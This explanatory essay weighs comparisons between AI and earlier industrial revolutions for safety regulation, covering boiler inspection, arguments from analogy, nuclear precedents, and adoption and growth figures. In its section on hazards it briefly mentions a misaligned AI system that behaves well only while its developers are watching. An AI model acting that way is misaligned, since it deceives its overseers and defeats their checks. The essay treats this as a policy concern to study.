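# AI and Earlier Industrial Revolutions: What the Comparison Implies for Managing Safety

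## The comparison and the terms it needs

Steam power and electricity made industrial societies much richer, but they also killed and injured many people. Boilers exploded, and electrical wires gave fatal shocks and started fires. Over the following decades, engineers, inspectors, insurers and legislators organised to prevent such accidents, and injuries became rarer. Many people now apply this history to artificial intelligence. They argue that AI will change the economy as much as steam or electricity did, so it also needs organised safety work, and needs it sooner because AI is moving faster.

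*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a student note in an American law review, concludes that rules for a new technology succeed when they combine technical expertise, central oversight and room to adapt. The US Congress passed three steamboat acts between 1838 and 1871, and only the last created a central inspection service. Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* argues that most inventions did both good and harm, and that the policy response largely determined how much harm.

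People who want fewer rules also use this history. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a G20 meeting that a country refusing AI now would be making about as bad a mistake as one that refused electricity a century ago. The Citizen's column *Is artificial intelligence (AI) now the new electricity?* accepts the comparison but uses it to argue for safeguards, since electricity comes with circuit breakers, qualified electricians and compliance certificates. The investor Marc Andreessen has likened resistance to AI to Britain's "red flag" laws, which required a man with a flag to walk ahead of a motor vehicle. Crooked Timber's *The red flag (not that one)* (2026) replies that Parliament wrote those laws for steam traction engines and dropped the flag in 1878, before anyone had built a petrol car. Pope Leo XIV also draws on the Industrial Revolution in his encyclical of May 2026, described in Fortune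 (2026), but as a precedent for the church's response to social upheaval, as Leo XIII did in 1891, rather than for technical safety.

### Industrial revolutions, general-purpose technologies and frontier AI

An industrial revolution is a period in which new machines and ways of organising work change how most of an economy produces. The first began in Britain in the late eighteenth century. Economists usually trace each one to a general-purpose technology, which has many uses across the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) contrasts this kind of technology with a better bread oven, which makes only bakers more productive. Steam power drove mills, pumps and locomotives. Electricity came into wide use from the late nineteenth century, and computing and communications technology from the late twentieth.

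In each case, the gains required reorganizing work as well as adopting the machine. Steam power required moving workers into factories, electrification required rebuilding production lines, and computers required reshaping the administration of firms. Kishtainy thinks AI is probably a general-purpose technology too, and a new way of coming up with ideas, although its contribution to productivity has so far been modest.

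Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models at a given time. In late 2026 these are large models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They write prose and software and answer questions on most subjects. Increasingly, they also work as agents, carrying out a series of actions on a computer without a person approving each one.

The phrase "at a given time" matters because a fixed numerical definition goes out of date quickly. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models whose training cost more than \$100 million and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. By early 2025, according to *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, Anthropic had trained a model with just under that many operations for a few tens of millions of dollars. A developer could soon have trained a model that passed the computing threshold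 but was exempt because it cost too little.

### Hazards and safeguards

A pressure cooker is a small steam boiler, and it can explain most of the vocabulary of safety engineering. With the lid locked and the heat on, the pot holds steam well above atmospheric pressure. This is a hazard, which means a state of a system that can lead to harm if conditions turn unfavourable. The cook is unhurt, and the cooker will probably work normally. But if food clogs the vent while the heat stays on, the pressure rises until part of the cooker fails.

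A pressure cooker's safety valve is a protective device, meaning a safeguard that acts after a hazard has arisen. It opens when the pressure passes a set point. An ordinary pan with a loose lid doesn't build up pressure, so it needs no valve. This is inherent safety, which means removing a hazard from the design so that no protective device is needed against it. The pan cooks more slowly, and it is inherently safe only against bursting, because it can still scald the cook.

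Safety management is the continuing work of finding hazards, reducing them, assigning responsibility, checking that safeguards work and learning from failures. With a pressure cooker, for example, the maker tests valves and gaskets, someone at the company is responsible for the results, and the owner cleans the vent. If lids start to burst, the maker recalls the batch and changes the design. The valve is only one part of this system, and it may not work if nobody has cleaned it for five years.

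A common-cause failure occurs when several safeguards fail together because they share a weakness. Bean foam, for example, can clog both vents on a pressure cooker, so the second vent adds less safety than it appears to. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a product is safe enough for a stated use. The cooker's maker may write one if it has to persuade a regulator. A burns unit at the local hospital adds resilience, which is the capacity of a society or system to withstand harm from any source and recover from it.

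System safety is the branch of engineering that treats safety as a property of the whole system, including people and organisations. For a pressure cooker, the system includes the cook and the instruction booklet as well as the valve. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) cites Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of the field, who describes it as managing hazards through analysis, design and management procedures. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, applies her lessons to AI and finds no consensus on how to diagnose and eliminate the new hazards. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) adds that nobody can judge a system's safety without considering the context in which it is used. For example, a cooker that is safe in a home kitchen may not be safe on a rolling ship.

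An AI system is aligned if it pursues what its developers and users intend. Alignment has no counterpart in kitchen appliances, because a cooker has no goals for its maker to check.

### How an argument from analogy works

An argument from analogy moves from a familiar source case to a less familiar target case. Here steam boilers or electric wiring are the source and AI is the target. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) defines analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds across different sets of elements, so two things can be analogous without looking alike. This shared pattern can lead people to project conclusions from one case to the other.

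An argument by analogy starts from a source that has features P₁ to Pₙ and a further feature Q. The target has counterparts of P₁ to Pₙ, so it probably, or at least plausibly, has a counterpart of Q. In the argument about AI, the shared features include many uses across the economy, fierce competition between producers and early accidents. Q is that organised safety work reduces the harm. The cases also have known differences, any of which might block the inference to Q.

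Counting similarities and differences doesn't show how strong an argument from analogy is, because a similarity can be real but irrelevant to the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* gives an example. "Has the same colour as", said of swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with", said of line segments. Swans of the same colour tend to flock together, but nobody would infer from the shared rules that congruent line segments gather in groups.

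So the argument needs an account of which similarities are relevant. The philosopher Mary Hesse required that the shared features be causally linked to the inferred one in the source case. She also required that the target not be known to lack any essential property or causal relation of the source. Physicists once reasoned about heat as if it were a fluid, then discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved. On Hesse's view, this discovery ruled out the analogy because conservation was central to the theory of fluid flow.

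Her causal rule is probably too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory and inferred a thirteenth, that metal points would attract it. He had a strong correlation but knew of no causal link. Paul Bartha's later version is less strict. It requires a clear connection, causal or otherwise, between the shared features and the inferred one in the source case, and no critical difference that would stop the same connection from holding in the target.

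To apply Bartha's test to boilers, we need to know why safety work succeeded. TÜV NORD's *A brief history of the steam engine* lists poor maintenance, design flaws, excessive pressure and lack of water among the common causes of explosions. An inspector can check for all of these. If that is why inspection worked, the argument about AI depends on whether AI's hazards also have causes that someone can check for, and steam's share of the economy is irrelevant.

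The law review note instead attributes the connection to qualified inspectors, uniform standards and a central authority. Under this explanation, AI passes the test more easily, since a government can set up an agency for any industry. But inspectors would achieve little without something reliable to measure, so the institutional explanation depends on the physical one.

Even a good analogy may support only a modest conclusion. The encyclopedia distinguishes arguments that make a conclusion probable from those that make it worth taking seriously. Franklin, after drawing his analogy, called for an experiment to test it. Similarly, a sound comparison with steam could give people reason to try established safety methods on AI without showing how well those methods will work.

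### Size, speed and the type of hazard

People who compare AI with the Industrial Revolution often fail to distinguish how large the change is, how fast it comes and how its hazards arise. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, combined size and speed when he said that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever a human mind can, could have "10 times the impact of the Industrial Revolution… 10 times faster" (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). Taken literally, ten times the change in a tenth of the time is a hundred times as much change per year. He was forecasting the effects of systems that, by his own account, do not yet exist, and neither figure describes how those systems might harm people.

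The size of a technology's economic effect is a poor guide to its dangers. Steam, electricity and computing all reorganised whole economies, but steam exposed people to boiler explosions, electricity to shocks and fires, and office computers mostly to a loss of privacy. Safeguards for one technology also do not carry over to another, since a boiler's safety valve offers no protection against a short circuit.

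Harm does not rise in step with use, either. In 1934, when barely a tenth of British households owned a car, cars killed more than 7,000 people, according to Crooked Timber. Today cars are everywhere, but road deaths are below 2,000 a year. Nuclear weapons endangered whole civilisations without transforming how people earn a living. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) in effect accepts that economic change and danger are separate, since he uses the Industrial Revolution as the precedent for AI's economic effects, nuclear technology for its risks, and the past fifty years of computing for its continuity with what came before.

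Speed bears on safety more directly, because societies have usually learned from accidents, which takes time. Robert Fulton's steamboat went up the Hudson in 1807, and Congress created the central inspection service 64 years later. At ten times the pace, a government would have about six years for the same series of disasters and corrections. Hassabis describes a change "unfolding over a decade instead of a century" in The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*, but he expects to need several more major advances first.

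Claims about speed also need to distinguish invention from diffusion, the spread of a technology into actual use. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts, whose work Kishtainy summarises, found that steam's gains came only after 1830, because the sectors using steam had been too small a part of the economy to matter much. Those who see AI as a normal technology expect a similar lag. Such a lag would give institutions time to adapt, but it is less reassuring about hazards than about jobs, because a boiler can explode the day its owner first lights it, even if steam has barely affected the wider economy.

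The most disputed of these matters is how AI's hazards arise, and a critical difference is most likely to be found there. Brianna Rosen, an Oxford specialist in cyber policy, thinks the usual comparisons give a false sense of security. In Cybernews' *We think we've seen tech revolutions before*, she points to AI's speed and scale, and to the lack of agreement among leading experts on whether alignment can be solved. If the danger lies in what a system pursues, inspecting it is harder than inspecting a boiler, because a misaligned AI system might behave well only while its developers are watching.

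*Unsafe at any AUC* focuses instead on harms already under way where organisations use AI models as parts of larger social and technical systems, and says that the controls against failure may come from outside the model. On this view, the older industries are a closer match for AI, since their engineers have long had to deal with operators, managers and software as well as machinery. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), by an international group of experts, takes an intermediate position. It recommends tools from nuclear safety and biosafety, such as planned audits and redundant defences, but says that extending safety engineering to general-purpose AI needs further work.

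Each of these matters needs different evidence. Growth figures help measure size. Dated adoption figures and the record of how long legislatures took to act on boilers help measure speed. Evidence on the type of hazard comes from accident histories, comparisons with nuclear power, aviation and medicines, theories of why accidents happen, trials of engineering methods on working AI systems, and reports of what has gone wrong with AI so far. The whole argument also rests on the historical premise that organised safety work made injuries rarer, and that better hospitals and richer societies would not have done so on their own. Injury records from before and after the introduction of safety rules provide a test of that premise.

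## Reviews of how the comparison is argued

Supporters and opponents of new AI rules can both cite the nineteenth century because the comparison supports at least four arguments, each with its own premises.

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| From size | Industrialisation changed most of the economy and hurt many people. AI will change the economy at least as much. | AI may do as much harm, so it needs safeguards to match. |
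| From delay | Legislators acted on dangerous machines only after decades of injury. They will be as slow with AI unless they start now. | Governments should act before the injuries mount up. |
| From engineering | Engineers learned to make dangerous machines acceptably safe. AI has hazards that engineers can find and reduce in similar ways. | Established safety methods can make AI safe. |
| From cost | Early rules slowed useful machines and prevented little harm. AI is useful, and rules made now would be early. | Governments should hold back. |

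Demis Hassabis argues from the size of the change. Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI* reports that he published an essay in July 2026 repeating his estimate that AI would be ten times as big as the Industrial Revolution and ten times as fast. More than 200 economists and industry leaders had made a similar comparison the day before, according to Exame's *Abundância ou catástrofe?* (2026). Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes a standards body to which developers would at first volunteer their most capable models "for review up to 30 days before release". A formal requirement could follow once the tests had proved effective. The body could also coordinate a slowdown if it found major risks, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026).

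Hassabis's proposal relies so little on the comparison with the Industrial Revolution that someone who rejected the comparison altogether could still accept his plan. He bases his case for safeguards on harms specific to AI, namely cyberattacks now and perhaps nuclear and biological threats later. He models the standards body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers, rather than on a factory or boiler inspectorate.

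Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told an audience at an International Monetary Fund meeting to expect "even more change than what we are expecting" and to "prepare accordingly" (*Import AI 477*, 2026). He thinks AI may change how often people invent new general-purpose technologies. If he is right, the history of any one of them, including steam, is a weaker guide to what comes next.

The economist Paul Ormerod clearly makes the argument from delay in *Warnings on AI from the Industrial Revolution*, though the harm he has in mind is poverty. He describes how spinning machines cut the labour needed to prepare 100 pounds of cotton from about 50,000 hours to 300. Handloom weavers prospered at first because there was so much more yarn to weave. Then power looms ruined them, and the hardship and unrest took at least a couple of decades to subside. He concludes that the government "needs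 to be planning now". *Why the hubbub about AI is nothing new* (Jassem, 2026) shares the general premise that industry tends to develop faster than the laws meant to govern it.

To make this an argument about safety, one has to replace the example of the weavers with that of people burned or crushed by machines, and the remedy changes too. Retraining, which might have helped a weaver, would not have protected a passenger on a steamboat with a weak boiler. Early action doesn't guarantee good results either, as the first two steamboat acts showed.

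Advocates of the argument from engineering mostly look to industries newer than steam power. The Irish Times' *AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry* (2026) states the argument in its title. Akash Wasil and colleagues want AI developers to show that certain risks stay below limits fixed in advance, as nuclear regulators require of plant operators. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, summarizes such writers' view as being that regulation "can build on proven frameworks". Their argument is weak where it assumes that AI's hazards, like a boiler's, have causes that someone can check for.

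Marc Andreessen's comparison with the red-flag laws is an argument about the burden of regulation. *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary* (Schlott, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, supports a related premise, that "Tech Makes Lives Better, Not Worse". But this premise doesn't show whether regulation helps or hurts, because lives may have improved in spite of regulation, or partly because regulation removed some of technology's harm.

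The arguments from delay and from cost can both be sound, since a legislature may regulate boilers too late and road vehicles too early. Choosing between the arguments for AI would require knowing what would have happened if the old rules had come earlier or not at all. The argument from delay also depends on the argument from engineering, because early action prevents injuries only if someone knows what to require.

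### What a comparison can offer when the cases differ

Sophia Hatz, of Uppsala University, has systematically reviewed one branch of this reasoning, the comparison between AI and nuclear technology. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports, combining terms such as "arms control" and "nonproliferation" with "artificial intelligence". She then read titles, abstracts and introductions to select works that were mainly about AI's risks or governance and explicitly drew on nuclear technology, history or strategy.

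Hatz excluded works that discussed the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case or theory, works that made no recommendation about AI, and works that argued only for applying existing law to particular uses, such as autonomous weapons. She added some titles from reference lists and sorted the final 43 works by the problem they addressed.

Scholars who study how to govern a technology while it is still emerging look at the years from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the first proposals for international control. Katja Grace examined the physicist Leó Szilárd's campaign to keep fission research secret, and found that it had limited or ambiguous success. Toby Ord points out that Soviet spies got past the security of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. He infers that an AI developer can't count on a secret lead that leaves time for safety work at the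 end.

Other works deal with rivalry between states. They mostly reject the phrase "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, since AI has so many civilian uses, but they borrow ideas from the Cold War. Stafford and colleagues built a mathematical model that combines features of nuclear rivalry and patent races. In it, investment in safety can increase the total risk because it encourages competitors to deploy immature systems sooner. The result is theoretical, but it challenges the assumption that more safety work always means less harm.

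Another group considers international institutions, above all the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors deal with physical material, whereas AI software is hard to monitor and changes quickly. Several authors therefore suggest controlling advanced computer chips as governments control uranium. Sastry and colleagues, who develop this idea, admit that chips are harder to detect because they aren't radioactive. They also note that releasing a trained model has no direct nuclear parallel.

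The last group of studies is the newest and comes closest to safety management as engineers understand it. They examine how governments regulate nuclear power, often alongside aviation, medicines and finance. They recommend risk limits set in advance, an outside overseer with its own technical experts, rules on who pays for a disaster, and reporting of accidents and near misses. Hatz calls this group "quite optimistic".

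Her main finding is that an analogy can be useful even when the two cases differ a great deal. She identifies three uses that don't require one to copy a policy from the old case to the new:

- **Concepts.** Deterrence theory gives scholars a vocabulary for rivalry between AI powers. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted "mutual assured destruction" into "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which the threat of sabotage discourages any state from racing for dominance.
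- **Warnings.** The Baruch Plan, an American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body, failed. Scholars ask which AI proposals might fail in the same way.
- **Policy ideas.** Statesmen once discussed international control of atomic energy in earnest, so an equally ambitious plan for AI deserves a hearing.

The claim is convincing for concepts and policy ideas, which only have to be worth considering. Warnings need more support because each rests on an explanation of why something failed. Boudreaux and colleagues think the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it would have preserved American dominance, and they warn against AI treaties that lock in one country's lead. Zaidi and Dafoe also blame Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. If secrecy was the main cause, a fair AI treaty could still fail for lack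 of openness.

Hatz adds that discovering that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI is itself a lesson. That is true, but drawing the lesson requires knowing which conditions made the policy succeed. So an analogy used as a warning must still meet Bartha's requirement for any analogy, that the features of the old case be clearly connected to its outcome.

A review of arguments can't show whether their lessons are true. Hatz recorded what scholars inferred from nuclear history but didn't check whether anyone had reduced harm by applying a lesson to AI. Agreement among the 43 works is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because many of them reason from the same few episodes, such as the Manhattan Project and the Baruch Plan. Hatz notes, citing Ord as well as Zaidi and Dafoe, that nobody can rerun history with one thing changed. Her selection rules probably also favour the analogy.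 She reports plenty of criticism, but the rules would exclude a critic who dismissed the comparison briefly and recommended nothing.

### How the choice of comparison directs attention

An analogy can affect policy whether or not it is sound. In *AI is Like…*, a 2023 review from the Institute for Law & AI, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas examined how this happens. He drew on research in technology law and short case histories from internet and AI policy, then collected 55 analogies for AI. He sorted them into five groups: what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for, and what side effects it has. For each analogy, he listed the issues it brings to policymakers' attention.

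Maas calls his survey non-exhaustive, and it doesn't measure how common each analogy is. Surveys of the public can help measure this. *From tools to thieves* (2025) collected people's own metaphors for AI from a nationally representative sample of more than 12,000 Americans between May 2023 and August 2024.

Maas's main finding is that analogies influence policy at every stage. They affect what inventors build, which effects scholars study, which harms reach the political agenda, which remedies seem natural and how courts apply the law. For example, the US military described the internet as "cyberspace", a domain of conflict like land or sea, which helped expand its role in cybersecurity and justify a new Cyber Command. Maas thinks analogies are better or worse suited to a purpose, rather than simply right or wrong. *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy*, a summary of his work in The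 Regulatory Review, notes that each analogy brings out some features of AI and obscures others.

The effect can be modest. Maas cites a 2011 experiment in which some participants read about crime as a "beast" and others as a "virus". Most people in both groups preferred law and order, but the majority was smaller in the "virus" group, which put more emphasis on remedies like those of public health.

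His list covers the Industrial Revolution in three descriptions of AI: as a "fourth industrial revolution", as "the new electricity", and as a revolutionary technology on a par with farming or industry. Beside these he lists the industrial base, political economy, inequality, the relative value of capital and labour, and effects on the course of history. None of the three entries includes accidents or safety. He lists product safety beside the analogy between AI and a commercial product, and accidents beside the description of AI as a complex system. Policymakers who hear that AI is the new electricity are therefore likely to think first about jobs and growth, and anyone who wants them to consider safety has to raise it separately.

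The three precedents that Makrehchi uses, which he calls "lenses", divide the subject in much the same way. Most of his safety measures come from the nuclear one:

| Lens | Precedent | Main recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Nuclear technology | Safety cases, outside audits, incident reporting, tracking of computing power, export controls |
| Transformation | Industrial Revolution | Retraining, wage insurance, competition policy, open standards, public access to computing |
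| Continuity | Personal computers, the internet, smartphones | Open models, privacy by default, security for personalised systems |

He takes one idea close to safety management from the Industrial Revolution. Nineteenth-century manufacturers made quality uniform through interchangeable parts and control of the production process, and he thinks benchmarks and standard evaluations now serve a similar purpose for AI. His other lessons from the period concern wages, ownership, cities and pollution. He also qualifies the risk lens because AI spreads far more easily than nuclear technology. He therefore thinks arms-control treaties may be too slow a model and oversight must work at "software speed".

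Makrehchi finds history reassuring on the whole. He lists seven great disruptions, from the invention of writing to the internet, and concludes that each eventually became governable. One of them is the Columbian Exchange, the movement of people, crops and diseases between the hemispheres after 1492, which he says states and markets absorbed. But its epidemics killed a large part of the population of the Americas, so a disruption can count as governable and still be a catastrophe for the people who live through it. His list also includes only disruptions that a civilisation survived to record.

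He does propose a better, forward-looking test. Familiar methods of governance are working if audits, incident reports and deliberate attempts to make systems misbehave reduce harm reliably, and they are not working if harm grows faster than oversight. The results would be evidence about AI itself, which a list of earlier revolutions cannot provide.

### Rules for effects and rules for machinery

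A government that accepts the argument from delay still has to decide what to regulate. In his essay for Brookings, Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, argues that legislators regulated the effects of using railways, such as freight rates and the safety of workers, rather than the tracks and switches. With the telegraph, they were concerned with whether customers had access on just and reasonable terms, not with the wires. He wants AI regulated the same way, and compares regulating the technology itself to regulating the wind instead of making houses stormproof.

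Wheeler sees two difficulties with applying this to AI. The first is that one purpose-built agency could oversee the railways because their effects were narrow, whereas AI will drive cars, fly planes, run homes and help to fight wars. He therefore thinks oversight has to spread through every level and department of government, and be more agile than the public sector usually is. The second is that AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies such as the spindle, which took almost 120 years to spread beyond Europe and so gave regulators time to catch up.

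His advice conflicts with other lessons from history. The law review note on steamboats favours central oversight, and several writers in Hatz's review want a single external body for AI. The disagreement is partly about what to regulate. A hospital regulator may be the best judge of an AI tool that reads scans, but it makes little sense for hospital, aviation and banking regulators each to test whether the same underlying model can help with a cyberattack. Hassabis's standards body would examine the models and leave most of their uses to others.

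The historical claim is also oversimplified. Steamboat inspectors did examine the machinery, because they could see from a boiler's condition that it might explode before anyone was hurt. Rules about effects work better for harms that appear gradually and can be corrected, such as unfair freight rates, than for explosions, where the first visible effect may be a dozen deaths.

Wheeler concentrated on visible effects partly because he thought research on human-like AI was advancing more slowly than people feared. That judgement now looks wrong, since Clark told his audience in October 2026 that AI was already contributing to its own development. Wheeler's advice still holds for unfair lending or monopoly power, where regulators can see the effect and correct it, but it offers much less protection against a dangerous ability that nobody notices until someone uses it.

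### The charge of false security

Brianna Rosen's objection is broader than any of these because it applies to any comparison of AI with earlier technologies. She argues that likening AI to the printing press or the Industrial Revolution may make people feel that they already know how to cope with it. In remarks that Cybernews reported in October 2026, she also expressed doubts about alignment and said that governments can see little of companies' unreleased models and are short of technical staff.

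As an example, she said that the United States came close to boarding a ship over an alleged nuclear cargo, and risked a confrontation with China, before officials realised that AI had invented the intelligence report behind the operation. The story rests on her account, and it is a better example of overreliance on a faulty tool than of an AI with its own aims. Officials have trusted bad intelligence before, but the story does show how an AI error can spread far through an organisation before anyone checks it.

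*Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* (2023), a post on a theoretical computer science blog, makes a more sweeping version of the objection. It describes modern AI as fundamentally new and too poorly understood for confident predictions or analogies. It expresses particular suspicion of articles claiming that AI is nothing new because it is just like some earlier invention.

The best reply is that a comparison need not reassure anyone. Ormerod uses the Industrial Revolution to alarm his readers, and Hatz shows how much scholars learn from where an analogy fails. Rosen's own case also depends on comparison, since nobody can call AI unusually fast without some idea of how fast other technologies were. Her remedies are familiar too. She wants governments to create incentives for companies, and journalists and the public to press leaders for action, much as campaigners did over factories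 and mines. The post's appeal to ignorance is also limited, because people who understand AI too poorly to predict whether old safety methods will work cannot conclude that those methods will fail.

This reply answers the charge of complacency but not Rosen's point about alignment. A government can hire engineers and demand access to unreleased models, as earlier governments hired inspectors and sent them aboard ships. Those inspectors knew roughly what a sound boiler looked like, but AI researchers have not agreed on what evidence would show that a highly capable system is aligned. They can't learn this from the history of steam.

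## Growth and adoption figures

The argument from delay works only if a technology can spread faster than a legislature can respond. Economists have measured how fast steam and electricity spread and how much each added to growth. Both technologies spread slowly and took a long time to raise growth. Some writers expect AI to be slow too, and find that reassuring.

### How much steam added to growth

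Growth accounting divides a country's economic growth among its causes. In the simplest version, output grows because there is more capital, because there is more labour, or because people use both more efficiently:

ΔY/Y = s_K(ΔK/K) + s_L(ΔL/L) + ΔA/A

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and A is efficiency, which economists call total factor productivity. The weights s_K and s_L are the shares of national income that go to capital and labour. Economists cannot observe efficiency directly, so they estimate its growth as what remains of output growth after subtracting the capital and labour terms.

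Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, adapted this method to a single technology by giving steam engines their own term. Engines could raise output per worker in two ways. If each worker had more engine power, the contribution to growth was the growth rate of engine power per worker multiplied by engines' share of national income. If the power became cheaper, the saving to the economy was the fall in the yearly cost of one horsepower multiplied by the horsepower in use.

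Between 1870 and 1910, steam power per worker grew by 3.9% a year, and income from engines made up about 2.2% of national income. Multiplying the two gives 0.09 percentage points of growth a year. Over the same forty years, the yearly cost of a horsepower fell from £7.9 to £4.0 in constant prices. With 9.659 million horsepower in use, the lower cost saved about £37.7 million, or 1.84% of national output, which adds 0.05 points a year. Stationary engines therefore added 0.14 points a year in total.

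Crafts made the same calculation for railways and added the results together:

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | All steam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

*Percentage points added each year to the growth of British output per worker.*

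Steam added almost nothing to productivity growth for about sixty years after James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769. Even at its peak, it added less than the 0.68 percentage points a year that computers and telecommunications added in the United States between 1974 and 1990. Economists at the time complained that they couldn't see computers in the productivity figures. Part of the gap between steam and computers arises because American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, but Crafts estimates that this accounts for less than 0.2 points.

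Steam contributed little at first because so little steam power was in use. Engine power per worker grew faster between 1760 and 1800 than between 1870 and 1910, but income from engines in the earlier period was only about 0.1% of national income. In 1830, water wheels still supplied as much power as steam.

Watt's engine ran at low pressure and burned a lot of coal. High-pressure engines needed less than half as much coal for the same power, but they required stronger boilers, which made economic sense for textile mills only from the 1840s. Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a general purpose technology* (the *Economic Journal* version), concludes that steam realised its potential only with high pressure after 1850. The higher pressure that made steam economical also made boiler failures more dangerous, because the steam burst out with more force.

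These figures don't show how much slower Britain would have grown without steam, because people would have invested in something else, such as more water wheels. They also leave out indirect gains, such as those from factories clustering in cities once they no longer needed a river. Crafts thinks most of the indirect gains came after 1850, which would make the delay look even longer. His later paper, *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (2020), uses better data and also finds slow growth. British output per worker rose by only about 16% in the fifty years after 1770.

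### Why electric motors took forty years

Electricity spread faster than steam, but still slowly. In 1899, according to the economic historian Paul David (1990), 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. Both shares took roughly two more decades to reach 50%.

Electricity was slow to change manufacturing because factories had been built around steam power. A steam engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine, so the machines had to stand close to the shaft. BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* describes the older factories as dark and dense for this reason. Many owners at first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts, so they gained little.

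Manufacturers later gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft, but the large gains came when each machine had its own motor. A manufacturer could then put up a light, single-storey building, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and alter one department without stopping the rest. But this usually meant building a new factory. David attributed the delay to "the unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants", as quoted in Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*.

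David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, found that efficiency in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929, when manufacturers finally rebuilt their factories. Over that decade, electricity's share of factory power rose from just over half to nearly 80%. Efficiency growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, as one would expect from a general-purpose technology.

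The surge had other causes besides motors. Large regional power companies had made electricity much cheaper. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and real industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier, so employers had more reason to use labour efficiently. David and Wright think the surge needed both the motors and the change in the labour market.

David's later paper, *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000), argues more generally that a new general-purpose technology needs new buildings, skills, forms of organisation, habits and regulations. These typically take decades to develop, and the gains are not guaranteed. Including regulations among these needs complicates the use of electricity's history to argue against rules for AI.

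### How fast AI is spreading

Individuals have taken up AI quickly. ChatGPT reached about 100 million users within two months of its release in November 2022, and 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024. Firms have been slower to adopt it. In July 2026, 22% of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI in at least one part of their business.

The effect on productivity is harder to see. The study that produced the 40% figure estimated that people used generative AI for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, raising labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Both ends of the range imply that people produce about a quarter more in an hour of work with AI than in an hour without it. That is a large gain for the person doing the work, but the effect on the whole economy is small because most working hours don't involve AI.

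AI models change fastest. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks them, the median leading model stays at the top for about seven weeks.

Crafts's calculation helps explain why these measures change at such different speeds. A technology's contribution to growth depends on how good it is and how much of the economy uses it. A better model can improve the technology quickly, but wider use depends on people changing how they work. Anyone with a phone can try a chatbot in a minute, but a firm that wants to rely on one has to decide which records it can access, who checks its answers and who is responsible when it is wrong. Raising productivity across the firm may mean reorganising whole departments, just as electrification meant rebuilding factories.

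Figures for individual use can easily mislead, as Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025). Generative AI reached 40% of American adults in two years, while personal computers reached only 20% in three. But a computer was expensive and a chatbot can be free, and the comparison ignores how many hours people spent using either. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI may have spread more slowly than personal computers by some measures.

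In a guide to the essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they distinguish giving people access to a tool from getting them to use it. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months but took about another year to reach 200 million. In 2025, almost a year after OpenAI added models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. OpenAI raised that share sharply by making ChatGPT choose the model automatically. This is some evidence for their view, since a change in the product increased use in a way that better models had not, but it also shows that a company can remove some barriers to use in a day.

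Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI has probably spread slightly faster than it would have if people had needed to buy new equipment first. Kishtainy expects AI to raise productivity sooner than earlier technologies did, because computers raised it sooner than steam did. The slow spread of steam and electricity is therefore a reason to expect some delay with AI, but we can't use it to predict how long the delay will be.

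### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they expect its largest effects to take decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. They divide the process into four stages: researchers invent methods, companies build products with them, people and firms adopt the products, and finally organisations, customs and laws adjust.

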